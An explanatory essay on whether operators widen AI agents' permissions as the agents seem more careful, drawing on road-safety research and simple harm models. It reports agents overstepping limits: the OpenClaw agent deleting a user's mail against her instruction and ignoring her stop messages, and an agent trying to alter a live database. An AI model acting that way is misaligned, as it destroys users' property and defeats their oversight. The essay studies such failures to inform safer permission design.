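# Risk compensation when operators widen permissions for more cautious AI agents

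## What does it mean to widen an AI agent's permissions because it has become more careful?

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when they are better protected or danger seems lower. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. The idea came from road-safety research, and it may also apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as run commands, change files or send messages. An agent's operator, the person or firm that puts it to work, sets its permissions by deciding which systems it may use and when it must stop and ask. Developers try to make agents more cautious, meaning more inclined to avoid, or ask about, actions that are irreversible, destructive or beyond what the operator authorised. If operators respond by widening these agents' permissions, they may lose some or all of the safety that the caution provided.

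### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and connect to their mail, calendars and messaging accounts. For weeks Yue had used it on what she called a toy inbox, a small account with nothing important in it. Then she gave it her real one. According to her post on X, reproduced in Willison (2026), she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to".

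The agent started deleting anyway. Yue's screenshots show that she sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, starting with a question and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept running commands to trash old mail. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed the processes. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, other users later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the single word "stop", which none of her messages matched. The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its own messages, reprinted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

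Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a long session fills it, the software replaces the older text with a summary. The real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and by Yue's account the summary left out her instruction to wait. She was not certain this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and that she wondered whether she had missed one.

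Another user asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake. She answered that it was a rookie mistake and that she "got overconfident" after weeks of success on the toy inbox. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes a further post in which she wrote that OpenClaw had "gained" her "trust". Compaction may explain why the agent deleted the mail, but it had access to the mail because Yue had come to trust it.

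### Three ways an agent's freedom grows

The inbox case is an example of broader access because the agent did the same job on a more valuable account. In software work, a developer who has let an agent edit one project's files might also give it the password to the company's live database. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lists among the company's internal mishaps an agent that tried to change the structure of a live database, which went beyond what the user intended.

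Operators can also widen permissions by removing approval steps while leaving access unchanged. For a long time, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command. Many developers wrote rules that approve whole classes of command in advance, such as anything run through the Python interpreter. Since a Python program can do nearly anything on a computer, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing every command. An office worker also removes an approval step by letting an agent send emails that it previously only drafted. Egbon's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (2026) recommends giving the agent inbox access but warns against letting it send emails without approval.

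An operator can also lengthen the unsupervised run, the time an agent works without a person reviewing or interrupting it. Nuro, a self-driving company and one of the customers Anthropic describes, leaves research agents running overnight and has engineers review the finished code in the morning. A bookkeeper might start an agent on a quarter's invoices on Friday evening and look at the totals on Monday.

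Removing approval steps makes longer runs possible. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the complaint that, under the old default, a user could not start a large task and walk away because the agent would soon stop to ask for approval. Access can also widen while the approval requirement stays, as it did in Yue's case. Her requirement existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and the agent already had the tools to delete mail. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent can technically do from what the user intended. Yue's OpenClaw setup relied on the conversation to keep the two aligned.

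### Severe harm, exposure and offset

Severe harm means damage that is large and hard to reverse. Anthropic graded incidents from 0 to 10, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file on one's own machine, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. Yue's loss probably belongs near the lower end, because people can usually recover mail from a trash folder.

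Exposure is the expected amount of severe harm over a period, and it depends on how often agents act as well as how safe each action is. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 risky actions a month and one in 10,000 causes severe harm. Its operator should expect one such event every ten months. A more careful version fails half as often, so with unchanged use the operator should expect one every twenty months. If the operator is reassured by this and lets the new version take 2,000 risky actions a month, the expected rate returns to one every ten months. The offset is the share of the safety gain cancelled by the operator's changed behaviour, which here is 100 percent, a complete offset. At 1,500 actions a month it would be 50 percent, a partial offset. Above 2,000, the careful version causes more expected harm than the original did, which is a backfire. The arithmetic assumes that every event is equally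 bad, but broader access can make events more severe, since a mistake in a live database does more harm than the same mistake in a test copy.

Risk compensation can cancel some or all of a safety measure's expected benefit. Economists call this loss the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study argued that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of American car-safety rules. Neither term implies a complete offset, which is closer to risk homeostasis, a separate and more disputed idea that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and act to restore it whenever it drops. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the Covid-19 pandemic, distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis. It defines risk compensation as a causal relation in which one behaviour makes a bad outcome less likely but induces another that makes it more likely. Its title describes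 the compensation as "at best partial".

Moral hazard, a related term, means taking more risk because someone else bears the loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) equates it with risk compensation and raises the question of whether agents that can easily undo their mistakes will try less hard to avoid them. However, risk compensation can occur without moral hazard. A driver who speeds up because of better brakes still risks their own life, and Yue risked her own mail.

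### The hypothesis as a chain

The claim that caution in agents leads to risk compensation has four links:

1. The agent becomes more cautious.
2. Operators notice.
3. They widen its permissions because of what they noticed.
4. Exposure fails to fall.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. An agent may become more careful without its operators noticing, because caution mostly consists of not doing things, and a branch left undeleted draws no attention. Operators may also see caution that is not there. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can happen. The agents it tested committed no violations in an ordinary chatbot setting, but failures appeared in stress tests that combined ambiguous instructions, pressure to get results and the power to act. Users who rarely meet that combination see a long run of compliant behaviour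 and may infer that the system is safe.

The causal claim in the third link is the hardest part to establish, since usage logs can show permissions widening over time without showing why. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users turned on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without approval prompts, more often than new users. The study presented this as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust", but also noted that Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so part of the change may come from people adjusting the tool to their preferences as they get to know it.

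Expected harm can fall even when operators widen permissions out of trust. The operator in the example above compensated for the safer agent by going from 1,000 to 1,500 risky actions, and expected harm was still lower than before.

### Trust, fatigue and ability

Operators widen permissions for at least three reasons that look alike from outside, and only one of them is risk compensation proper.

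One reason an operator might widen an agent's permissions is that its good behaviour has earned trust. The operator sees the agent hold back or ask at the right moments, concludes that it needs less watching, and loosens the rules. If this is the cause, we would expect the operator to tighten the rules again after a visible lapse, and to give wider permissions to the more visibly careful of two equally capable agents.

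Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to approval prompts because they see so many. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts and suspects that many click by reflex, although most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Fatigue can also lead people to switch the prompts off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode, in which an automatic check replaces human approval, because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks. An engineer who bypasses them may have no view on whether the agent is careful. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

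An agent's caution can also lead an operator to widen its permissions out of fatigue. An agent that asks about more things produces more prompts, and an annoyed operator may turn them all off. The added caution then helps cause the wider permissions, even though the operator never came to think of the agent as safer. A study that recorded only caution and permissions would count this as risk compensation.

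The remaining cause is greater ability. An agent that can complete a day's work is worth leaving alone for a day, and harder jobs need more access. Operators may grant that access while fully aware of the danger. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, one participant described teams that hold back safeguards for the sake of efficiency: "Everyone knows it is dangerous". Such a team sees no less danger than before, but it now gets more benefit from the agent, and it would probably make the same choice with a less careful agent of equal skill.

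New models often improve in ability and caution together, so it is hard in practice to tell which of the two led an operator to widen permissions. Operators also have other reasons. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked developers what would make them grant an agent more autonomy. The developers wanted reliability, but more than half of the responses also called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. Some of this depends on backups and access limits around the agent, regardless of its judgment.

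### What the inbox incident can show

Yue's explanation suggests that she acted out of trust, since she wrote that the agent had won her confidence. Fatigue is a poor explanation, because she kept the requirement to ask and didn't mention being tired of prompts. The agent's usefulness must have played some part, since Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw was already archiving old mail in other accounts when she told it to check "this inbox too". But she did not write that it had become more capable.

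The case still lacks the first link of the chain, because nobody has reported that OpenClaw became more cautious during those weeks. Yue had only seen more uneventful sessions, which were weak evidence of how the agent would handle a large inbox. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation as an experiment. They told an agent to suggest deletions from an inbox but not to act until told, let the session grow past 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compacted it, and then sent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing without approval before compaction. After compaction, it did so in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. The experiment used one model and cannot settle what happened on Yue's computer, but it shows that an agent can follow an instruction in short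 sessions and still fail in long ones. A trial on a toy inbox that never triggered compaction therefore could not have revealed the problem.

The evidence that trust caused the wider access consists of a few posts that Yue wrote after the incident, one of them in reply to a critic. Overconfidence is easy to diagnose in hindsight, and she might have connected her real inbox as readily after two days without problems as after several weeks. The public records also disagree about the damage. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) states that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) notes only a report that it "attempted to delete" them.

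We also can't infer a rate from a single loss, and a rate is what exposure measures. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Yue's first post had drawn close to 10 million views by early March. Her job title surely helped. Other operators may have moved an agent from a test account to a real one after a good trial and lost nothing, and would have had little reason to post about it.

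## Did safer cars and roads lead people to take more risk?

Road-safety researchers have the rates that the inbox case lacks. Governments count crashes and deaths every year, and new safety rules often take effect in one place before another, so researchers can compare the two. Their studies go back half a century and disagree. Some found that drivers offset nearly all of a device's protection by taking more risk, while others found no change in driving.

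### Peltzman's study of American car-safety rules

In the 1960s the United States began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels in new cars. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to test whether these rules had saved lives. According to a literature review by Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Peltzman estimated how the death rate before regulation had depended on alcohol, young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then used those estimates to project the death rate for the regulated years and compared the projection with the actual rate.

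Peltzman wrote that auto safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). He judged that more risk-taking had offset virtually all of the safety gain. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Accidents that damaged only property also became more common.

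Peltzman explained this with a model of a rational driver who wants both safety and what he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and less effort. Driving faster raises the driver's chance of death. A padded dashboard makes a crash less likely to kill, so speeding adds less risk and drivers choose more of it, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. The model does not predict how much more, so Peltzman's finding of a complete offset came from his data and not from his theory. A driver could speed up somewhat and still end up safer than before, which Vrolix notes is the likely result.

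*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which belts and the required car designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. Critics who reworked Peltzman's figures found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict death rates in the years before regulation. This failure is serious because his result depends entirely on the difference between projected and actual deaths. If the projection is wrong for years without any rules, the difference in later years can't show what the rules did.

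Crandall and Graham repeated Peltzman's analysis in 1984 with data up to 1981. According to Vrolix, they added factors that Peltzman had left out, such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads and motorways. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars. American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, and vehicle standards account for most of the fall. Peltzman also made a weaker claim in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), that drivers took somewhat more risk after the rules came in, and only that claim still holds up.

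### Risk homeostasis

In 1982 Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, proposed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, in which drivers adjust their behavior to keep the risk they feel at a target level. If the road feels safer than that, they speed up or pay less attention until the feeling of risk returns to the target. In his theory, a country's long-run accident rate depends only on how much risk its people will tolerate. Better brakes or wider roads would therefore help only temporarily, if at all, and lasting improvement would require lowering the target, for example by rewarding drivers who have not crashed.

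Wilde's best-known example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Insurance claims fell by 40 percent and returned to normal after six weeks, while deaths took two years to return to their old level, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). This is good evidence that people drive carefully when a road feels dangerous and relax as they get used to it. But changing sides did not make Swedish roads permanently safer, so the case can't show whether drivers would offset a permanent improvement by taking more risk.

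Most researchers reject risk homeostasis. According to Vrolix, the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik complained that Wilde explained neither how people set their target level of risk nor how anyone could measure it. Without a separate measurement of the target, the theory fits any outcome. If deaths fall and stay down, a defender can say that the target fell. The theory's testable predictions have mostly done badly. Evans and Graham studied all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987 and found that seat-belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent, roughly what engineers had predicted from the belts alone. Evans and Graham therefore rejected the theory.

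### Taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes

The experiment most favourable to Wilde took place in Munich. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer, and they had performed well in tests. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) tested the prediction that drivers would cancel this benefit by driving less carefully. The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cabs with or without the brakes. They collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, then data on driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

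Drivers with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than drivers without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. According to Vrolix, they also drove faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less well, braked hard more often and had more near-conflicts with other traffic. In a further year of records, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

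This is strong evidence because the drivers did not choose their own brakes, whereas people who buy safer cars may differ from people who don't. The Munich researchers also observed the change in behaviour directly, while Peltzman had only inferred it from death rates. But the study covered only one fleet of professional drivers, who probably earn more when they drive faster. The difference was also not significant, so the brakes could have had a modest benefit or done modest harm.

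Sagberg and colleagues (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, filmed taxis on the road between Oslo and its airport. Cabs with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for cabs without them. The drivers compensated less for airbags. The researchers did not assign the cabs at random, but their result agrees with the result from Munich.

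Crash records for ordinary cars with anti-lock brakes are harder to interpret. Evans and Gerrish, in a 1996 study that Vrolix summarises, found that on wet roads these cars were 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops faster gives the car behind it less time to react, which could explain the second figure and would cancel part of the benefit even if nobody drove differently. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries and concluded that drivers had probably traded the added safety for speed. The Munich and Oslo studies make that explanation plausible, but the absence of a benefit does not prove it.

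### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts offer a test because they protect only people inside cars. If belts lead people to drive less carefully, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise. Harvey and Durbin found that after Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, while pedestrian deaths rose by 7.8 percent and cyclist deaths by 13.4 percent. They warned that the increases might have other causes. Evans and Graham also found increases in American states with weakly enforced belt laws, of 8.7 percent in pedestrian deaths and 14.3 percent in cyclist deaths.

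These percentages are larger than the 8 percent fall among car occupants, but they apply to far fewer deaths. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year. An 8 percent fall in occupant deaths saves about 2,800 lives a year, while even a 14.3 percent rise in all other deaths adds only about 700. By this rough estimate, the added deaths offset at most about a quarter of the lives saved.

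*Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* (Lund and Zador, 1984) compared changes in driving in two neighbouring Canadian provinces, Newfoundland, which had just passed a seat belt law, and Nova Scotia, which had not. Belt use rose from 16 to 77 percent of drivers in Newfoundland and barely changed in Nova Scotia. The researchers recorded how fast people drove, how closely they followed other cars, whether they stopped at amber lights and how they turned across oncoming traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers became slower relative to Nova Scotia drivers on four-lane expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. Lund and Zador concluded that the hypothesis had no merit as an explanation of what happens to deaths and injuries after such laws.

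Some of the older evidence for compensation may also come from a statistical error. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, note that people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts cause none of the deaths. To avoid this error, they looked only at changes in belt use that came from new laws, in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They could reproduce some earlier findings of compensation, but after this correction belt use had no significant effect on deaths among people outside cars.

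Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. This shortfall could arise without compensation, because people who buckle up only when a law forces them to may differ from people who already did, in ways that make the real benefit smaller than the laboratory one.

Houston and Richardson (2007), in *Risk Compensation or Risk Reduction?*, used state data from 1985 to 2002 and found that people both inside and outside cars were safer after belt laws. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent, and in most versions of the analysis deaths outside cars did not change. But when they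 gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in three of four versions after states moved from weak to strong enforcement, which they describe as consistent with risk compensation.

The test misses some risk-taking, since a belted driver who speeds on an empty road and hits a tree does not add to pedestrian deaths. Two smaller experiments reviewed by Vrolix measured speed instead. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts around a track and found that those who started without a belt and then put one on sped up. Janssen had people drive 105 kilometres of Dutch motorway and found that drivers who did not normally wear belts went faster when they had to wear one. Both groups had recently driven without a belt and could feel the difference. That may be why these experiments found an effect and the roadside observations in Newfoundland did not, although most Newfoundland drivers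 were also new to belts.

### Racing drivers

Car racing lacks many of the complications of public roads. In NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, the cars are similar, the organisers require the same safety equipment in all of them, and records exist for every race. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, measured how NASCAR drivers responded as the cars became safer between 1972 and 1993. According to Building Speed, they estimated that a 10 percent improvement in safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. They also followed five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, and found that even they had more accidents as the cars improved.

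If a 10 percent improvement makes injury 10 percent less likely in each accident, and 2 percent more recklessness causes 2 percent more accidents, injuries fall by about 8 percent instead of 10. On this rough estimate, the extra recklessness offsets a little under a fifth of the gain. Andrew Maness later studied 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found a stronger response of up to 3.8 percent, according to the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014). By the same arithmetic, that would offset up to about a third of the gain.

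Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a major NASCAR safety rule and found that accidents on the track increased afterwards, as did the risk to spectators and pit crews. According to Econlib, the head-and-neck restraints in this study had almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. So the drivers kept most of their added safety, while people without the equipment faced more danger.

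Formula One is one of the few cases in which added risk-taking fully offset safety improvements. Potter, in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. *Notes on risk compensation*, an economic analysis, suggests that racing drivers might compensate more than others because they gain more from taking risks. Driving slightly faster can win a race, whereas on an ordinary trip it saves a few minutes.

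Risk compensation occurred in many of the settings studied, but it usually cancelled less than half of a safety measure's direct benefit. In some settings, such as Newfoundland after the belt law, researchers searched carefully and did not find it. Complete offsets, as in Munich and Formula One, were uncommon and occurred among professionals who had something to gain from speed.

### Hedlund's four conditions

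In a lecture to injury-prevention researchers, James Hedlund (2000) reviewed the evidence and tried to explain why people compensate for some safety measures and not others. Vrolix sets out Hedlund's answer as four conditions: people must notice the measure, it must affect them, they must have a motive to change their behaviour, and they must be free to change it. Hedlund expects no compensation if any condition is missing.

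Operators of AI agents are least likely to meet the visibility condition, because much of an agent's caution goes unseen, whereas a driver feels better brakes at every stop. Operators do hear about caution from developers, and they notice when weeks go by without trouble. The psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg, whose model Vrolix also reviews, argued that danger grows when people's sense of safety rises faster than their actual safety. Summer Yue's weeks with the toy inbox fit this pattern.

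Hedlund's second condition, effect, covers both the task and how safe the person feels. A more careful agent affects its operator by making fewer mistakes that someone has to repair. An operator who once spent a weekend restoring a database would probably feel the improvement, but one who uses an agent to summarise articles might not, because its mistakes never did much harm.

Many operators have a strong motive to widen permissions. A firm that lets agents run overnight gains a whole night of work, and one that gives them access to its live systems can assign them jobs they could not do before. A commuter who speeds gets home only a few minutes early, so in this respect these operators are more like racing drivers. The motive is weaker for people who use an agent for ten minutes a day and are at the screen anyway.

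Operators differ in how much control they have over the risks they take. Drivers have a lot because police do not strictly enforce most traffic laws. A developer working alone has even more, and can turn off an AI agent's approval prompts in seconds. An employee whose company sets permissions centrally can't do this, however much they trust the agent. In such a company, any risk compensation happens when managers or security staff revise the policy.

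An operator who meets all four conditions could plausibly compensate, but we can't predict from the conditions whether they will, or by how much. Newfoundland's drivers noticed their seat belts and could have driven faster, but they didn't. Perhaps they were already driving as fast as they wanted to.

Elvik adds that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. The Oslo taxi drivers followed this pattern, responding more to brakes than to airbags. An agent's caution prevents accidents, like brakes, and backups limit the damage, like airbags. If the pattern carries over, a careful agent will lead operators to take more risk than good backups will. However, the NASCAR drivers responded to equipment that only protected them in a crash. They knew exactly what the equipment did, and an operator who has just tested a backup might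 know just as well what it does.

Operators differ from drivers in who is hurt by their mistakes. A driver who misjudges the brakes may die, and fear of that presumably limits how much safety drivers are willing to give up. An operator who misjudges an agent may lose customers' data or an employer's money without being hurt. Drivers seem to be less careful with other people's safety than with their own, if the harm to pit crews in NASCAR and to pedestrians in some of the seat-belt studies is a guide. Operators might therefore give up more of a safety gain than drivers typically do. But firms also have contracts, auditors and reputations to protect, which could lead them to give up less, and we can't tell from crash statistics which influence is stronger.

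### The levee effect

Drivers can also stop taking extra risk at any moment by slowing down. Widening an agent's permissions is more like building behind a levee, because permissions tend to stay in place once granted and other work comes to depend on them.

A levee is a bank that keeps a river off its flood plain. It stops small and medium floods, so the land behind it stays dry for years and begins to look safe. People then build houses and businesses there that they would not have built before. When a flood is large enough to overtop or breach the levee, the water reaches far more property than it would have if nobody had built the levee. Researchers call this the levee effect.

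Suppose a river floods once every ten years and does $1 million of damage each time, an average of $100,000 a year. A levee then holds back all but one flood in a century. If nobody builds anything new, the average falls to $10,000 a year. If people build until a breach would cost $5 million, the average is $50,000, still half of what it was. If they build until a breach would cost $15 million, the average is $150,000, which is more than before the levee. Even this outcome isn't necessarily a mistake, since the new buildings are worth something to the people who use them, but it is one if they built because they believed the river could no longer flood them.

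In the crash studies, compensation showed up mainly as more accidents. Behind a levee, floods are less frequent, and compensation shows up as greater damage from the rare flood that gets through. This is hard to detect, because a researcher who counted floods over the first 30 years would probably conclude that the levee was a complete success. Residents probably would too, since the levee has stopped the small floods that used to remind them of the river.

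A careful agent could have the same effect on its operator. An agent that damages a test file every month gives its operator reason to keep it away from anything important. If a better version makes no small mistakes for a year, the operator may connect it to the customer database, the payment system and the company's email, one at a time and each for a sensible reason. Failures would then be rarer, but a single one could affect all three systems. No study has yet measured whether operators behave this way, so the levee effect shows only how it could happen.

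An agent may be worse than a levee in one respect, because giving it more to work with can make it more likely to fail, as Yue believed had happened with her larger inbox. Building a house on a flood plain does little to make the river rise.

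## When would a more careful agent leave total harm unchanged or higher?

In the earlier example of 1,000 risky actions a month, the operator cancelled a careful agent's safety gain by doubling the number of actions. Operators can also drop review and connect the agent to more valuable systems. A fuller calculation shows when these changes together leave total harm unchanged or higher.

### The harm identity

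The expected harm from an agent over a month is the product of four numbers:

H = N × p × m × L

N is the number of actions the agent takes, p is the chance that an action is dangerous, and m is the chance that review, by a person or an automatic check, misses a dangerous action. L is the average loss when a dangerous action goes through. The formula is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict how operators behave. Each kind of permission affects a different term. Giving an agent more work raises N, dropping approval steps raises m, and connecting it to more valuable systems raises L.

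The figures in the following table are invented. One unit of loss might be a day spent restoring files.

| Situation | N | p | m | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Agent four times as careful, same permissions | 1,000 | 0.25% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Review removed and twice as many actions | 2,000 | 0.25% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Access to systems where a loss is three times as large | 2,000 | 0.25% | 1 | 3 | 15 |

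With unchanged permissions, the careful agent cuts expected harm from 5 to 1.25. Its operator then stops reviewing its actions and gives it twice as much work, which brings expected harm back to 5. If the operator also gives it access to more valuable systems, expected harm rises to 15, three times the original agent's, even though each action is still a quarter as likely to be dangerous.

Total harm falls only if p falls by a larger factor than N × m × L grows. In the example, p falls by a factor of four. Doubling both N and m cancels that reduction, so any increase in L leaves the operator with more harm than before the improvement.

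Because the factors multiply, several modest changes can have a large combined effect. An operator who raises N, m and L by 60 percent each multiplies harm by about 4.1, slightly more than enough to cancel a fourfold gain in caution. In a company, three different people might make those changes: one manager assigns the agent more jobs, another reviews its work less often, and an administrator connects it to a new database. Each could justify the change by pointing to the safer agent, and any one of the changes alone would still leave total harm lower than before.

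Dropping review increases harm more when the review worked well, because m can't exceed 1. If reviewers caught nine in ten dangerous actions, dropping review multiplies harm by ten. If they caught one in twenty, it adds only about 5 percent, and an operator could reasonably call the approval step a formality.

People can also offset a reduction in L. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, which proposes ways for agents to undo failed transactions automatically, warns that easy recovery may tempt developers to let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants, so that users see fewer confirmation prompts. In that case L falls but p rises. The paper treats this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in working systems. Some losses are also hard or impossible to undo, such as a forfeited deposit or an email that the agent should not have read, and an agent that guesses more often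 would cause more of them.

### Why the old error rate may not hold

The break-even rule is easy to misuse because an operator usually knows p only from the agent's record under the old permissions, and wider permissions can change p.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested this with 1,200 runs of agents built on five models, across six kinds of work. The experiment varied how much pressure the agent was under to reach its goal, whether the constraints on it had degraded, and whether it was able to carry out an unsafe action. Agents lost control mostly when their constraints had degraded and they were also able to carry out an unsafe action. Neither condition had the same effect alone, and goal pressure mattered comparatively little. An operator who tries out an agent without access to the live database is therefore measuring p without one of the two main conditions for losing control, and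 adds that condition by granting access.

An agent's safety record can also depend on its instructions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared agents given a "trust" prompt with agents given a "warning" prompt with explicit safety reminders. The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour in most models, though Claude models had little room to improve because they rarely misbehaved under either prompt. If an operator deletes old warnings because the agent no longer seems to need them, some models may behave less safely, since the warnings were part of the reason for their good record.

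Review may affect p as well as m. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents' errors come in clusters. Forecasts that used an agent's recent errors did better than forecasts that did not, both on logs of coding agents and on 950 runs of a benchmark with conflicting goals. One error may cause the next. For example, an agent might misread a failing test, edit the wrong file, and then be misled by the result. If so, a reviewer who catches the first error prevents the later ones, and an operator who stops reviewing raises both m and p. However, hard tasks could also produce several errors in a row without one causing another, and the researchers describe this part of their work as exploratory.

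Access can also affect m. The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that people become less able to monitor and correct agents as the agents gain tools. For example, a reviewer who understands one project's files may not know what a command will do to the payment system. The survey does not measure this effect, but if it is real, connecting an agent to a new system raises both m and L, even when the operator keeps every approval step.

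For these reasons, the last row of the table could understate expected harm. If access to the more valuable systems also raised p from 0.25 to 0.5 percent, expected harm would be 30 instead of 15, even though the agent would still be twice as careful as the original.

### Trammell's model of how far to go

The identity gives the effect of a given change in permissions, but not how large a change an operator will choose. Philip Trammell built a simple model of that choice in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024). His main example is an AI lab deciding how capable a system to release, but the same mathematics applies to anyone deciding how far to push a risky technology.

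S is the amount of safety work that has gone into the technology, and C is how far the actor pushes it, measured by what that is worth to the actor. A single catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The chance of avoiding it, which Trammell calls survival, is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.718. This chance is 100 percent when C is zero and shrinks as C grows relative to S. If the catastrophe happens, the actor gets zero. Otherwise the actor gets C + k, where k is the value of doing without the technology altogether. The actor therefore chooses C to maximise

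e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Pushing C up by a small amount has two effects. It adds to the payoff if all goes well, which is worth e^(−C/S) per unit of C. It also makes the catastrophe more likely, which costs e^(−C/S) × (C + k)/S per unit. At the best choice the gain equals the cost, so (C + k)/S = 1, and therefore

C = S − k

If S is no greater than k, the formula gives zero or less, and the actor does not use the technology. If S is greater than k, substituting the best choice into the survival formula gives a survival chance of e^(−(1 − k/S)).

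If k is zero, this chance is e^(−1), or about 37 percent, whatever the value of S, because the increase in C cancels the benefit of the safety work. If k is positive, survival becomes less likely as S rises, so safety work is counterproductive. The next table applies the formulas with k = 1.

| Safety, S | Best choice of C | Survival at that choice | Survival if C were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
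| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

When S doubles, each further step reduces survival by half as large a percentage as before. The actor keeps going until the percentage gain in payoff from each step has also halved, which happens when C + k has doubled. If k is zero, C doubles, so the ratio of C to S stays the same, and so does survival. If k is positive, C has to more than double because k stays fixed. In the table, raising S from 2 to 4 doubles C + k from 2 to 4, but C rises from 1 to 3, so the ratio of C to S rises and survival falls.

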